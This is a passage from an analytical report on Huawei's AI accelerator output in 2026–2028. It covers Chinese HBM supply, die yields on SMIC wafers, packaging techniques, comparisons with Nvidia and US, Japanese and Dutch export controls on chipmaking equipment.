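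Reporting from late 2026 suggests less progress than the table. In August, The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT had begun making HBM3E in small quantities. In late October, Reuters' sources said the company had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers and expected limited production within two months. One source said its HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3, the previous generation, and would cost more than foreign equivalents. A month later, *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese maker was yet producing HBM in volume.

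These accounts don't strictly contradict the forecast of 30,000 wafers, which refers to the rate of wafer starts at the end of the year. Wafers that CXMT starts in December won't reach customers in finished accelerators until spring 2027. Epoch AI allows for this delay but still estimates that CXMT and XMC will supply enough memory for about 240,000 Ascend 950DTs in 2026. That would require at least 960,000 good stacks, which is hard to reconcile with Downing's description and CXMT's reported yields. Epoch AI's estimate is probably too high for 2026, though CXMT may deliver much of the missing memory in the first half of 2027.

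### Huawei's substitutes

Huawei has responded by designing accelerators around the memory it can get. In September 2025, Xu Zhijun, one of its rotating chairmen, announced two memory designs for the Ascend 950 series. *华为定制HBM方案曝光* (王, 2026) describes HiBL 1.0 as the cheaper design, for prefill and recommendation systems, and HiZQ 2.0 as the faster, for training and decoding.

| Accelerator | Memory capacity | Bandwidth | Probable source of memory |
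|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C (2025) | 128 GB | about 3.2 TB/s | Samsung and SK Hynix |
| Ascend 950PR (early 2026) | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | CXMT, not true HBM |
| Ascend 950DT (late 2026) | 96 or 144 GB | 4 TB/s | CXMT, XMC or smugglers |
| Ascend 960DT (early 2027) | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s | Largely Samsung and SK Hynix, reportedly |

The 950PR probably uses something close to LPDDR, the memory found in phones and laptops, which CXMT already makes in large quantities. Epoch AI infers this partly from a picture said to show the chip, in which the memory sits too far from the logic dies to be HBM. Patel and colleagues had dismissed such memory as unsuitable for the leading language models and for serving them at scale. Huawei partly avoided this problem by assigning the 950PR to prefill, where bandwidth matters less, and reserving HBM for the 950DT. It planned to ship 750,000 units of the 950PR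 in 2026, about half the Ascend chips Epoch AI expects it to make that year.

Epoch AI concludes that the smaller version of Huawei's 950DT probably has four eight-layer HBM stacks instead of four 12-layer ones, which would suit CXMT's present abilities. If Huawei were selling units with one of the four stacks dead, they would have 108 GB and 3 TB/s, but it lists the smaller version at 96 GB and the full 4 TB/s. Huawei has not named its supplier. The memory shortage has also raised prices. Huawei's indicated price for the card rose by 20% to 50% in two months to over 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). At the Shenzhen broker's price, four stacks would account for over 40% of that.

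Huawei's next model, the Ascend 960DT, needs even more memory. Huawei plans to release it in the first quarter of 2027 with 2.4 times the bandwidth of its predecessor, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). According to The Information's sources, as relayed by Stan, Huawei has told some customers that the chip will mostly use Samsung and SK Hynix memory and has asked some to find that memory themselves. SK Hynix says it has not supplied Huawei since 2020, and both memory makers say they follow export rules.

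The specifications make the report more believable. If the 960DT has eight stacks, each must provide 1.2 TB a second, which is about what foreign HBM3E provides and more than CXMT's version seems to deliver. Eight stacks at $4,000 each would cost $32,000, not far below the indicated price of a complete 950DT.

Huawei is also working on a different kind of HBM, with built-in memory controllers and 4,096 data pins, twice as many as HBM4. Its engineers are due to present the design at the International Solid-State Circuits Conference (ISSCC) on 16 February 2027. The extra pins would help China, whose memory is a generation behind, because slower pins could deliver the same bandwidth. At 4 gigabits per second each, 4,096 pins carry about 2 TB a second, the same as 2,048 pins at 8 gigabits per second.

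However, Huawei bonds five whole wafers together before cutting them, so it can't throw out bad dies first. If 90% of the dies on each wafer work, all five layers will be good in only 59% of stacks, and at 80% that falls to 33%. Spare circuits can rescue some flawed memory dies. A five-layer stack also holds less data than one with eight or 12 similar layers. 王 notes that nobody outside Huawei knows whether the design has any connection to the Ascend line. A conference paper can demonstrate a working sample long before a factory can make it cheaply, so the design is still weak evidence about supply in 2027.

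### Packaging and hybrid bonding

Epoch AI assumes that one package in five fails, which is a rough estimate rather than a measured yield. Each failure costs more as memory prices rise. A spoiled 950DT contains $16,000 worth of HBM at smugglers' prices.

Huawei's plans will make packaging harder. The company aims to double performance with each generation from the Ascend 950 to the 970, a fourfold gain by late 2028. Epoch AI expects SMIC's N+4 process to increase density by only about 20%, so Huawei would have to get most of the remaining 3.3-fold gain, approximately, from larger dies or more dies per package. Its packaging partners are also trying to catch up with TSMC, which plans packages with an area equal to 14 maximum-size dies in 2028, up from 5.5 in 2026.

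The Chinese packaging firms JCET and Tongfu are also building capacity to make the vertical connections and stack the dies for CXMT's HBM. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron stack their own HBM. Patel and colleagues think that competition among several Chinese firms will speed up development. Because several firms are involved, the United States can't slow Chinese HBM by restricting CXMT alone.

Huawei's most ambitious designs depend on hybrid bonding, which uses no solder. The manufacturer polishes two surfaces extremely flat, lines up their copper pads and presses them together, so that both the pads and the insulating material around them join. This allows far more connections in the same area, reduces the energy and delay of each signal, and makes a stack thinner. But a stray particle or slight misalignment can spoil the bond. Tom's Hardware reports that SK Hynix has put off using the technique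 until HBM5. The Chinese company YMTC already uses hybrid bonding for flash memory.

China can still buy much of the equipment. The table shortens Epoch AI's survey of the tools and their status under export controls.

| Step | Main suppliers | Controlled? |
|---|---|---|
| Etching the vertical holes | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Lam yes, Tokyo Electron no |
| Filling them with copper | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Yes |
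| Thinning wafers | DISCO, Accretech | Limited restrictions |
| Cutting wafers into dies | DISCO, Panasonic and others | No |
| Bonding wafer to wafer | EV Group | No |
| Hybrid bonding of dies to a wafer | Besi, Applied Materials | No |
| Checking alignment and defects | KLA, Onto Innovation, Camtek | No |

Two layers can be joined face to face, but a third needs dense connections through the middle layer's silicon. The controls are therefore tightest on the tools Huawei would need to go beyond two layers. They also cover some equipment for conventional stacking, such as the Korean firm Hanmi's bonding machines for HBM3. Patel and colleagues consider this a minor obstacle, because CXMT can run older machines more slowly at little extra cost.

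Sales figures suggest that Chinese companies are stocking up on hybrid bonders. China's share of sales at Besi, the leading Dutch maker of these machines, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. Besi also makes other packaging machines, so not all of that growth came from hybrid bonding. China is also developing replacements, and Naura introduced a hybrid bonder in March 2026.

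### LogicFolding

Huawei wants to use hybrid bonding to stack logic on logic, a technique it calls LogicFolding. The technique splits a circuit across two layers of silicon, so some signals travel a short vertical distance instead of crossing the die on a long wire. The transistors remain 7 nm- or 5 nm-class, but about twice as many can fit in the same footprint. Huawei hopes to match the density of a 1.4 nm process this way by 2031.

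Huawei is starting with folded phone chips. Epoch AI's timeline puts a partly folded Kirin processor in the Mate 90 phone in 2026, followed by several more generations of folded phone chips and the first folded accelerator, the Ascend 990, in 2030. Huawei reports that the 2026 Kirin has 54% higher density, 41% lower power and a 13% higher peak clock speed.

The last two gains do not occur together. Huawei measured the power saving with the new chip at 2.5 GHz and 0.9 volts, and its predecessor at 2.75 GHz and 1.1 volts. Switching power is proportional to clock speed and to the square of the voltage, so those reductions alone would save about 39%. If Huawei's claim of equal performance holds, folding let the chip do the same work at the lower clock speed and voltage. Huawei's engineers will also present a folded phone chip at the February conference, in a paper whose title refers to "full-chip"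 partitioning, according to IT之家's *华为将在ISSCC 2027展示五层混合键合HBM、逻辑芯片3D堆叠等先进技术* (2026). Epoch AI understood that Huawei had folded only the most critical parts, so the paper may show whether Huawei can now fold a whole chip.

Accelerators will be much harder to fold into two layers. A phone processor draws perhaps 10 W, while an Ascend draws hundreds, and heat from one layer has to escape through or around the other. The current for both layers must also pass through a small area. Huawei is working on power delivery and has another ISSCC paper on a stacked voltage regulator meant to help supply more than a thousand amperes to AI processors.

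Stacking also lowers yield, because both layers must work. At the defect density in Epoch AI's Kirin example, about half of two-layer stacks of phone dies would work, compared with 12% for the Ascend 950's dies and about 1% for 800 mm² dies. These figures exclude bonding failures. Bonding only dies that have passed testing would avoid much of the loss, but Epoch AI says LogicFolding depends mostly on bonding whole wafers.

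LogicFolding reduces a chip's footprint but not the amount of silicon it needs, since SMIC still has to print both layers. If scanners limit SMIC's output, LogicFolding could give Huawei better accelerators but not more of them. Nvidia is also expected to stack logic in 2028, on a 1.6 nm-class process.

### Whether memory or wafers set the limit

Several independent signs point to a severe shortage of HBM. In trade talks, Chinese officials asked Washington to relax its controls on HBM. According to Patel and colleagues, they did not ask it to relax those on lithography tools or access to TSMC. CXMT is starting to produce HBM even though it expects to discard most of its output. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei had enough logic dies for about 1.2 million Ascend chips in 2025 but would make only 805,000 because it lacked memory.

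That last estimate assumes that SMIC has more advanced capacity than Nikkei Asia's sources reported, but even on the lower figure, memory looks scarcer than chipmaking capacity. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.07 million Ascend 950s of both kinds in 2026. A wafer holds roughly 140 dies of 400 mm², of which about 33 would work at the 23% yield that Goldman Sachs attributes to SMIC. With two dies per accelerator and a 20% loss in packaging, Huawei would need about 7,000 wafers a month, over a third of an output of just under 20,000. That would leave some capacity for phone chips and Huawei's rivals, but not much.

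The 950PR contains no HBM, so Huawei could have planned for more than 750,000 units if SMIC had wafers to spare for millions more accelerators. It may not have done so because customers want only so many chips with slow memory, because ordinary memory was also too scarce in 2026, or because good logic dies are in shorter supply than SemiAnalysis believes. HBM is therefore best understood as the limit on accelerators for training and decoding, not on every chip Huawei sells.

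There is a reasonable case for expecting Chinese HBM production to grow quickly. CXMT stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024, and its DRAM production has expanded faster than forecast. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues didn't expect it to reach 490,000 DRAM wafers a month until 2030, but the newer estimates imply 500,000 in 2028. They correctly expected it to be capable of making HBM3E in 2026. Epoch AI considers an optimistic scenario in which China makes 2 million DRAM wafers a month by the end of 2030 and uses 30% of them for HBM, which would be 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026.

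To make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), CXMT has to convert production lines and add equipment for etching, filling and stacking. Converting those lines means making less ordinary DRAM, which is scarce and profitable, in exchange for HBM stacks that mostly fail testing. The state could press CXMT to convert them anyway, but low yields would still make each extra stack expensive. Memory will therefore probably remain the limit on how many high-bandwidth accelerators Huawei can make through 2027.

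The position in 2028 is much less certain. If CXMT increases its output from 30,000 to 100,000 HBM wafers as planned, and its yield rises from 25% to between 50% and 70%, its supply would grow seven to nine times. But a 960DT uses three times as much memory as the smaller 950DT, so the larger supply would support only two to three times as many accelerators. If Huawei put less memory in each chip, it could build more of them, and SMIC's wafer supply would become the limit sooner.

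## From wafers to total computing power

Only part of the silicon that SMIC processes ends up as AI computing power. Some dies fail, some packages fail, and some good dies have no memory to go with them. Public figures allow a rough estimate of the computing power that would result from 20,000 wafers a month, about the output that Nikkei Asia's sources reported, and from 100,000, the reported target.

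### Accelerators per wafer

The number of whole dies of area *S* that fit on a wafer of diameter *d* is roughly:

gross dies = π(*d*/2)² / *S* − π*d* / √(2*S*)

The first term is the wafer's area divided by the die's. The second term subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge, and equals the wafer's circumference divided by the diagonal of a square die of the same area. For a 300 mm wafer and the Ascend 950's 400 mm² dies, the result is 176.7 − 33.3, or about 143. The formula ignores the narrow saw lanes between dies. *Investigation of gross die per wafer formulas* (De Vries, 2005) gives coefficients that make such formulas more accurate for different die sizes and shapes, but the error without them is small compared with the uncertainty about yield.

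The yield formula used earlier, e^(−*DA*), is the simplest in common use, and IEEE's *Integrated circuit yield* calls it the Poisson model. Epoch AI's example of a 137 mm² phone chip with a 70% yield implies a defect density of −ln(0.70) / 1.37, or 0.26 defects per square centimetre. At that density, 35% of 400 mm² dies work, so a wafer has about 50 good ones. Each Ascend 950 needs two, so a wafer makes about 25 accelerators before packaging losses, or about 20 if one package in five fails.

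The table repeats the calculation for the Ascend 910C and its 665 mm² dies. Epoch AI scores the 910C on 16-bit arithmetic because the chip has no native 8-bit support. Epoch AI's totals imply that each 910C counts as about 0.79 of an H100.

| Per wafer | Ascend 950 | Ascend 910C |
|---|---|---|
| Gross dies | 143 | 80 |
| Yield | 35% | 18% |
| Good dies | 50 | 14 |
| Accelerators before packaging losses | 25 | 7 |
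| Accelerators after a 20% loss | 20 | 5.6 |
| H100-equivalents per accelerator | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| H100-equivalents per wafer | 10 | 4.4 |

The 950 is a weaker chip than the 910C, but a wafer of 950s provides more than twice as much computing power. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, treats the drop in performance from the 910C to the 950 as a possible sign that Chinese factories are struggling. The table supports that reading but also shows why the change was sensible. If every die worked, the 950's advantage per wafer would be only about 14%, so nearly all of the gain comes from avoiding defects. The comparison assumes that SMIC's newer N+3 process, used for the 950, produces as few defects as the older one, though N+3 could have 1.8 times as many before the advantage disappeared.

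The Poisson model probably underestimates yields for large dies. Defects tend to cluster, so some dies have several while others have none, as *Yield models* explains. B. T. Murphy of Bell Labs first accounted for this by letting the defect density vary. With the usual version of Murphy's formula, fitted to the same phone chip, estimated yields rise to 38% for the 950's dies and 22% for the 910C's.

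The assumed defect density matters much more. The 23% yield that Goldman Sachs attributes to SMIC's advanced production would give 13 Ascend 950s per wafer after packaging. A density of 0.14, the hearsay figure that SemiAnalysis reported for N+2 in 2023, would give 33. The estimates below assume 20 chips per wafer, but the true figure could easily be a third lower or two-thirds higher.

### What 20,000 and 100,000 wafers would provide

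A finished accelerator needs logic dies, memory stacks and a place on a packaging line, so:

finished accelerators = the smallest of what logic, memory and packaging allow

There is no good public figure for China's packaging capacity, so the next table estimates output from the supply of logic dies alone, less the 20% lost in packaging. It assumes a full year of production at a steady rate.

| Wafers per month | Share for AI | Ascend 950s a year | H100-equivalents | Ascend 910Cs a year | H100-equivalents |
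|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | All | 4.8 million | 2.4 million | 1.3 million | 1.1 million |
| 20,000 | One-fifth | 960,000 | 490,000 | 270,000 | 210,000 |
| 100,000 | All | 24 million | 12 million | 6.7 million | 5.3 million |
| 100,000 | One-fifth | 4.8 million | 2.4 million | 1.3 million | 1.1 million |

These numbers are much lower for the 950DT, the version with HBM, because the supply of memory limits production. By Epoch AI's estimates, Chinese and smuggled HBM together could equip about 320,000 of them in 2026. That is a third of what the supply of logic dies would allow in the smallest case and just over 1% in the largest. SMIC could make all the logic dies for them with about 1,300 wafers a month. Raising output from 20,000 wafers a month to 100,000 would not increase the number of 950DTs unless the supply of HBM also grew.

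This limit does not apply to the 950PR. Epoch AI expects 1.07 million Ascend 950s of both kinds in 2026. At a 35% yield, they would take around 4,500 wafers a month, slightly more than a fifth of a monthly output of 20,000. So for the two versions together, SMIC's wafers could run out at about the same point as the memory.

When output is growing, production time also affects how many chips are finished in a year. J.P. Morgan's analysts think SMIC needs about six months to process a wafer and packaging takes another two, according to 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*. Epoch AI allows five months in total. If China reached 100,000 wafers a month in January and used them all for Ascend 950s, it would finish 14 million that year on Epoch AI's timing and 8 million on J.P. Morgan's, instead of the 24 million in the table.

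### Millions of dies a month or a year?

Patel and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that SMIC would need at most 20,000 wafers a month to make "millions of Ascend die per month". At the time, that meant the large dies of the 910B and 910C. A wafer holds 80 of these, so 20,000 wafers hold only 1.6 million, and the statement could not be true even if every die worked. At an 18% yield, about 280,000 dies a month would work. The same number of wafers would produce about a million of the 950's smaller dies in working order each month, and reaching two million would require a 70% yield.

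The statement makes sense if "month" should be "year". At an 18% yield, 20,000 wafers a month provide 3.4 million of the large dies a year. Patel and colleagues also say that SMIC's entire advanced capacity could produce tens of millions a year, so less than half of it could not produce millions a month at realistic yields. Two publications that covered the article seem to have read the figure as annual. 3DTested wrote that 20,000 wafers could allow several million chips "annually", and The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* also gave the output per year.

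3DTested, citing SemiAnalysis, says that half of SMIC's output at a yield below 50% would give Huawei over 5 million dies in the last quarter of 2026. Half of 60,000 wafers a month for three months is 90,000 wafers, which hold 7.2 million dies. A yield below 50% would therefore leave fewer than 3.6 million working dies, well short of the 5 million claimed.

The annual forecast is easier to defend. Patel and colleagues thought Huawei could make over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had unlimited HBM. Assuming 60,000 wafers a month all year and a 20% packaging loss, that would require a yield of 22% if every advanced wafer goes to Ascend, or 43% if half do. A 22% yield is close to the Poisson estimate, but 43% is more than double that estimate and would be a considerable achievement for SMIC on dies this large.

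### Phones and rival designers

SMIC's advanced lines also make phone processors, which suit an immature process much better. A wafer holds about 459 Kirin dies of 137 mm², of which 321 would work at a 70% yield, compared with 14 working dies for the 910C. Patel and colleagues say SMIC gave Ascend a fairly low share of its capacity in 2025 because phone chips made better business sense.

That argument has weakened since Huawei moved to smaller dies and raised its prices. At the indicated price of about $37,000 each, 20 Ascend 950DTs from one wafer would sell for $740,000. Subtracting $16,000 per accelerator for HBM at smugglers' prices leaves $420,000, or about $1,300 for each phone chip the wafer could have provided. Huawei sells whole phones rather than chips, so the two uses may be closer in value than this suggests. But phones are no longer the obvious choice if Huawei has memory for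 the accelerators.

Making ten million Kirin chips takes about 2,600 wafers a month for a year. The same wafers could instead make around 620,000 Ascend 950s. Patel and colleagues see no strategic reason for Huawei to keep making so many phone chips, because Oppo and Xiaomi can still have theirs made by TSMC, so China would not run out of phones. But Huawei cannot use TSMC, so making fewer Kirin chips would shrink a phone business it has only recently rebuilt. Phone chips also help accelerator production, because their small dies let SMIC practise a new process before attempting larger ones.

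Cambricon is the largest competitor for the rest. TrendForce, citing Bloomberg's sources, reports that the company aims to ship about 500,000 accelerators in 2026, including up to 300,000 of its two most advanced models, the Siyuan 590 and 690. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* puts the yield on Cambricon's chips at roughly 20% and notes that SMIC would have to take wafers from other important customers to supply more. J.P. Morgan forecasts 300,000 to 350,000 large dies for Cambricon in 2026, which suggests that the company will miss its target. In July 2026, Liang and Li counted 15 chipmakers competing for SMIC's 7 nm-class capacity.

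J.P. Morgan's figures allow a rough estimate of how the wafers are divided among chip designers. The bank expected Huawei to receive 800,000 to 850,000 dies in 2026, counted as if each measured 700 mm². A wafer would provide about 12 good dies of that size, so Huawei's accelerators would use some 5,600 wafers a month and Cambricon's 2,200. That would leave about 12,200 of 20,000 wafers a month, enough for 47 million phone chips a year. Epoch AI says Huawei's phones sell in the tens of millions, so the reported output of just under 20,000 wafers a month is plausible, although smaller designers would also need some of those wafers.

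These allocations could change quickly. Factories run by Huawei would free capacity at SMIC for Cambricon, whose chips are popular with ByteDance. Patel and colleagues also believe that Huawei still gets server processors and networking chips from TSMC through shell companies. If that supply ended, SMIC would have to make them, leaving fewer wafers for Ascend.

### Epoch AI's estimate for 2026

Epoch AI bases its estimate on memory rather than wafers. It estimates how much memory Huawei can get from each source, works out which accelerator could use it, and divides by the amount each accelerator needs. The stockpiled Samsung stacks, at 16 GB each, are too small and slow for the 950DT, so Epoch AI assigns them to the older 910C. The table adds the H100-equivalents for each source. The 910C's figure is Epoch AI's total minus the figures for the 950s.

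| Accelerator | Source of memory | Units in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Foreign stockpile, stretched by HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce 5.9 million accelerators in the same year, with the combined computing power of 23 million H100s. Huawei would therefore produce about a quarter as many accelerators as Nvidia, but less than 4% as much computing power. At the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, Huawei's computing power would be at most 6% of Nvidia's.

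About 43% of Huawei's total depends on foreign memory, most of it from the shrinking stockpile. Huawei will have to replace that part of its output in 2027 to keep its total from falling. The supply of domestic HBM is also uncertain. Epoch AI reduces its 2026 estimate to a quarter of what it would otherwise be to allow for CXMT's gradual expansion and for production time, and even that is probably too high. If none of the 240,000 accelerators with Chinese HBM arrived before 2027, Huawei's total for 2026 would fall by 14%.

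The total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascend chips, but this isn't strong confirmation because Epoch AI based its number of 950PRs on Huawei's reported plan. In its wider tracking of AI chips, Epoch AI also takes Huawei's volumes from other analysts, but estimates Cambricon's from that company's revenue and annual report.

Huawei's revenue forecast is another way to check the unit estimates. The company expects about $12 billion from AI processors in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). If Huawei sells 1.5 million units in 2026, the average price would be $8,000, similar to the $9,400 implied by Epoch AI's estimate of 800,000 units in 2025. An average of $8,000 is far below the price of a 950DT, but half of the units are the cheaper 950PR, and Huawei may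 keep some chips for its own data centres. If the average price were $15,000, the same revenue would mean only 800,000 chips sold.

### Why the gap is narrower in memory bandwidth

Epoch AI also models what Huawei could make if its only HBM came from CXMT and XMC, leaving out the stockpile, smuggling and the 950PR. In that case, Huawei produces about 1% or less of the computing power that Nvidia does through 2028. In 2028, Nvidia produces almost 100 million H100-equivalents and Huawei just under 1 million.

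Nvidia produces more total computing power because it gets much more usable HBM and attaches more computing power to each gigabyte. Multiplying its advantage in each gives the overall gap.

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei with only domestic HBM | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73× | 11× |
| Computing power per gigabyte | 2.7× | 9× |
| Total computing power | almost 200× | about 100× |
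| Bandwidth per gigabyte | 0.96× | 2.9× |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71× | 32× |

China's progress in memory would cut Nvidia's first advantage by a factor of more than six, but Nvidia's faster chips would offset about half of that reduction. The 9× figure is uncertain because Nvidia has not settled the design of its Rubin Ultra accelerator. Reported memory sizes range from 192 GB to 1 TB, and Epoch AI assumes 256 GB. With more memory per accelerator, Nvidia would get less computing power per gigabyte and fewer accelerators from the same supply of HBM.

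Measured by total memory bandwidth, Huawei's output reaches 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028. Epoch AI says the gap is smaller than in arithmetic performance because memory bandwidth generally improves more slowly, so a lead of several years gives Nvidia less of an advantage. All 1.5 million accelerators expected in 2026, including those with foreign or slower memory, would have the bandwidth of about 1.15 million H100s, or roughly 5.5% of Nvidia's total.

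Bandwidth is the better guide for a company that mainly generates text for users, and arithmetic for one that mainly trains models. Huawei also compares better with Nvidia on price when chips are measured by bandwidth rather than arithmetic. Epoch AI assumes $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300, which has twice the bandwidth, so both chips offer the same bandwidth per dollar. But at the 950DT's more recent price of about $37,000, the B300 offers nearly twice as much bandwidth per dollar.

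Both measures are based on the hardware's theoretical peak performance. According to McGuire, DeepSeek's researchers found that the 910C performs about 60% as well as an H100. Its peak speed is 79% of an H100's. If every Ascend made in 2026 fell short by the same proportion, the 880,000 H100-equivalents would shrink to about 670,000. Huawei's software is a large part of the problem. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, so it went back to Nvidia.

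Larger systems could make up some of the difference. Huawei's Atlas 950 SuperPoD links 8,192 chips, up from 384 in the CloudMatrix, but data travelling between distant chips must share links that may be congested. Epoch AI thinks the design could work well for models made of many small "expert" networks, which exchange mostly tiny messages, but says Huawei has not published the measurements needed to check. Few customers would have a SuperPoD, because even on McGuire's most generous assumptions Huawei could build only about 600 by 2027, compared with almost 300,000 Nvidia racks.

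### When wafers would become the limit

If each wafer provides ten H100-equivalents, the 1 million H100-equivalents that domestic HBM supports in 2028 would need only about 8,300 wafers a month. If China had reached 100,000 advanced wafers a month by then, over 90% of them would have to go to phones, other processors or accelerators with slower memory.

By contrast, in Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for Chinese memory in 2030, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents. At current yields, that would take roughly 100,000 to 150,000 logic wafers a month. If half of SMIC's dies worked by then and N+4 provided 20% more computing power per unit of area, 58,000 to 87,000 would be enough. AI alone would then need most or nearly all of China's 100,000-wafer target.

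This scenario depends on the Ascend 980, for which Huawei has published no specifications. Epoch AI assumes that performance keeps doubling with each generation and calls the result a rough calculation. The total computing power would be only 12% to 18% of what Nvidia is expected to produce two years earlier.

Smuggling could not fill the gap either. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as it got from Chinese suppliers in 2028, its output would rise to about 11 million H100-equivalents, or 11% of Nvidia's. The memory would cost over $40 billion at Epoch AI's price of $15 per gigabyte, and more than $440 billion at the Shenzhen broker's quoted price. To use it all, Huawei would also need about 90,000 logic wafers a month at current yields.

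### How other forecasts compare

The table converts other forecasts for 2026 using the same values for each chip, and compares them all with Epoch AI's figure for Nvidia.

| Forecast for 2026 | Huawei accelerators | H100-equivalents | Share of 23 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, Chinese HBM only | 250,000–300,000 | 200,000–240,000 | 1% |
| McGuire, median case | 1 million | 650,000 | 3% |
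| Epoch AI | 1.5 million | 880,000 | 4% |
| McGuire, high case | 2 million | 1.3 million | 6% |
| Patel and colleagues, unlimited HBM | Over 5 million | About 4 million | 17% |

Assumptions about memory account for most of the spread. Patel and colleagues left out smuggling and dismissed slower memory as unsuitable, so their low case has no equivalent of the 750,000 950PRs in Epoch AI's forecast. Without those chips and the foreign HBM, Epoch AI's forecast falls to 240,000 units, which is close to their low case partly by coincidence. Epoch AI expects Huawei to get fewer domestic memory stacks than Patel and colleagues did, but the 950DT needs only four stacks, while the 910C, which they had in mind, has eight.

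McGuire does not model memory. McGuire's median case takes the high end of public estimates for 2025, 400,000 chips, and assumes production will grow to 1 million in 2026 and 2 million in 2027. The high case doubles each number. Both cases split the 2026 total equally between the 910C and the 950. McGuire also assumes that Nvidia will make 6.75 million accelerators in 2026, 14% more than Epoch AI assumes. Huawei's shares are therefore slightly smaller, at under 3% in the median case and about 4% in the high case.

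In McGuire's median case, Huawei doubles its output in 2027, while Epoch AI's method implies that it must first replace the exhausted stockpile. Huawei could make two million Ascend 950s only if CXMT expanded much faster than expected, or if most of the chips were 950PRs. McGuire still forecasts that Huawei's share will fall, to 1% in the median case and 2% in the high case, because Nvidia's chips are improving so quickly. McGuire calculates that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it with less than half of Nvidia's output.

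Bernstein, the most optimistic about supply, expects China's capacity to make AI chips to exceed domestic demand by 2028, according to Forkast. That is hard to reconcile with the memory estimates, or with Goldman's forecast of a wafer shortage lasting until 2035, unless Bernstein expects much weaker demand. For now, Huawei cannot fully meet demand at home and is limiting supplies abroad, according to a September 2026 Reuters report carried by Компьютерное Обозрение (*Huawei заявила про дефіцит AI-чипів та прискорення випуску нових поколінь*, 2026).

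Huawei also changed its plans that month, splitting the Ascend 960 into two versions and bringing the training version forward by three quarters (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). An earlier and faster chip should help Huawei's customers, but it may not increase China's total computing power. The 960DT needs three times as much memory as the smaller 950DT. If it is only twice as fast, as Huawei's roadmap implies, each gigabyte of memory moved to the new chip would provide a third less computing power.

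## Controls on chipmaking equipment and their effect on capacity

Foreign export controls are partly responsible for China's shortages of scanners, complete tool sets and HBM. In 2019 and 2020, the United States began restricting what Chinese chipmakers could buy, and Japan and the Netherlands adopted similar rules in 2023. These controls have kept all EUV machines out of China, but China has still added 7 nm-class capacity with older machines. In December 2026, the US Congress was preparing to vote on a much stricter law, the MATCH Act.

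### What the present rules cover

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the US export rules. It can require a licence based on who is buying, what the buyer's plant makes or what the machine can do.

The Entity List restricts exports to named companies. BIS added Huawei in 2019, SMIC in 2020 and the flash memory maker YMTC in 2022, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*. For SMIC, BIS said it would normally refuse licenses only for equipment "uniquely required" for chips at 10 nm and below, and would decide other requests case by case. Few machines meet that description, since a scanner that prints 7 nm-class chips can also print 28 nm ones.

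The October 2022 rule requires a licence to send American equipment, parts or materials to any Chinese plant that makes advanced chips, and it bars American citizens and companies from helping such a plant without a licence. The October 2023 rule expanded the list of machines that need a licence to be sent anywhere in China. The December 2024 rule expanded that list again and added controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

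| Measure | What triggers it | Steps of production affected |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List, from 2019 | The buyer is on the list | All steps at that company |
| US rule, October 2022 | The plant makes logic chips at 16/14 nm or below, DRAM at 18 nm or below, or flash with 128 layers or more | All steps at that plant, including help from American engineers |
| Japanese rule, July 2023 | The machine is one of 23 types | Cleaning, deposition, heat treatment, lithography, etching, inspection |
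| Dutch rule, September 2023, widened in 2024 | The machine is an advanced immersion scanner or one of certain deposition tools | Lithography, deposition |
| US rule, October 2023 | The machine meets a technical threshold | Mainly lithography, etching and deposition |
| US rule, December 2024 | The machine is one of 24 further types, or the product is HBM above a set density | Most steps of wafer processing, and the supply of finished memory |

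The rule covers HBM with a "memory bandwidth density", meaning the stack's bandwidth divided by its area, of more than 2 gigabytes per second (GB/s) per square millimetre. A typical stack covers about 110 mm², so its limit is about 220 GB/s. Each stack in Huawei's Ascend 950DT carries about 1,000 GB/s, more than four times the limit, and older generations of HBM also exceed it.

The Foreign Direct Product Rule also lets the United States claim jurisdiction over any product made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. *MATCHing Policy to Strategy* (2026), by CNAS, a Washington think tank that supports tighter controls, says this gives Washington "enormous leverage" because the whole chip industry uses American technology. In December 2024, BIS used the rule to control HBM from South Korea and many foreign-made chipmaking machines. But it exempted equipment exported from more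 than 30 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, so the most important foreign toolmakers are still subject mainly to their own governments' export controls.

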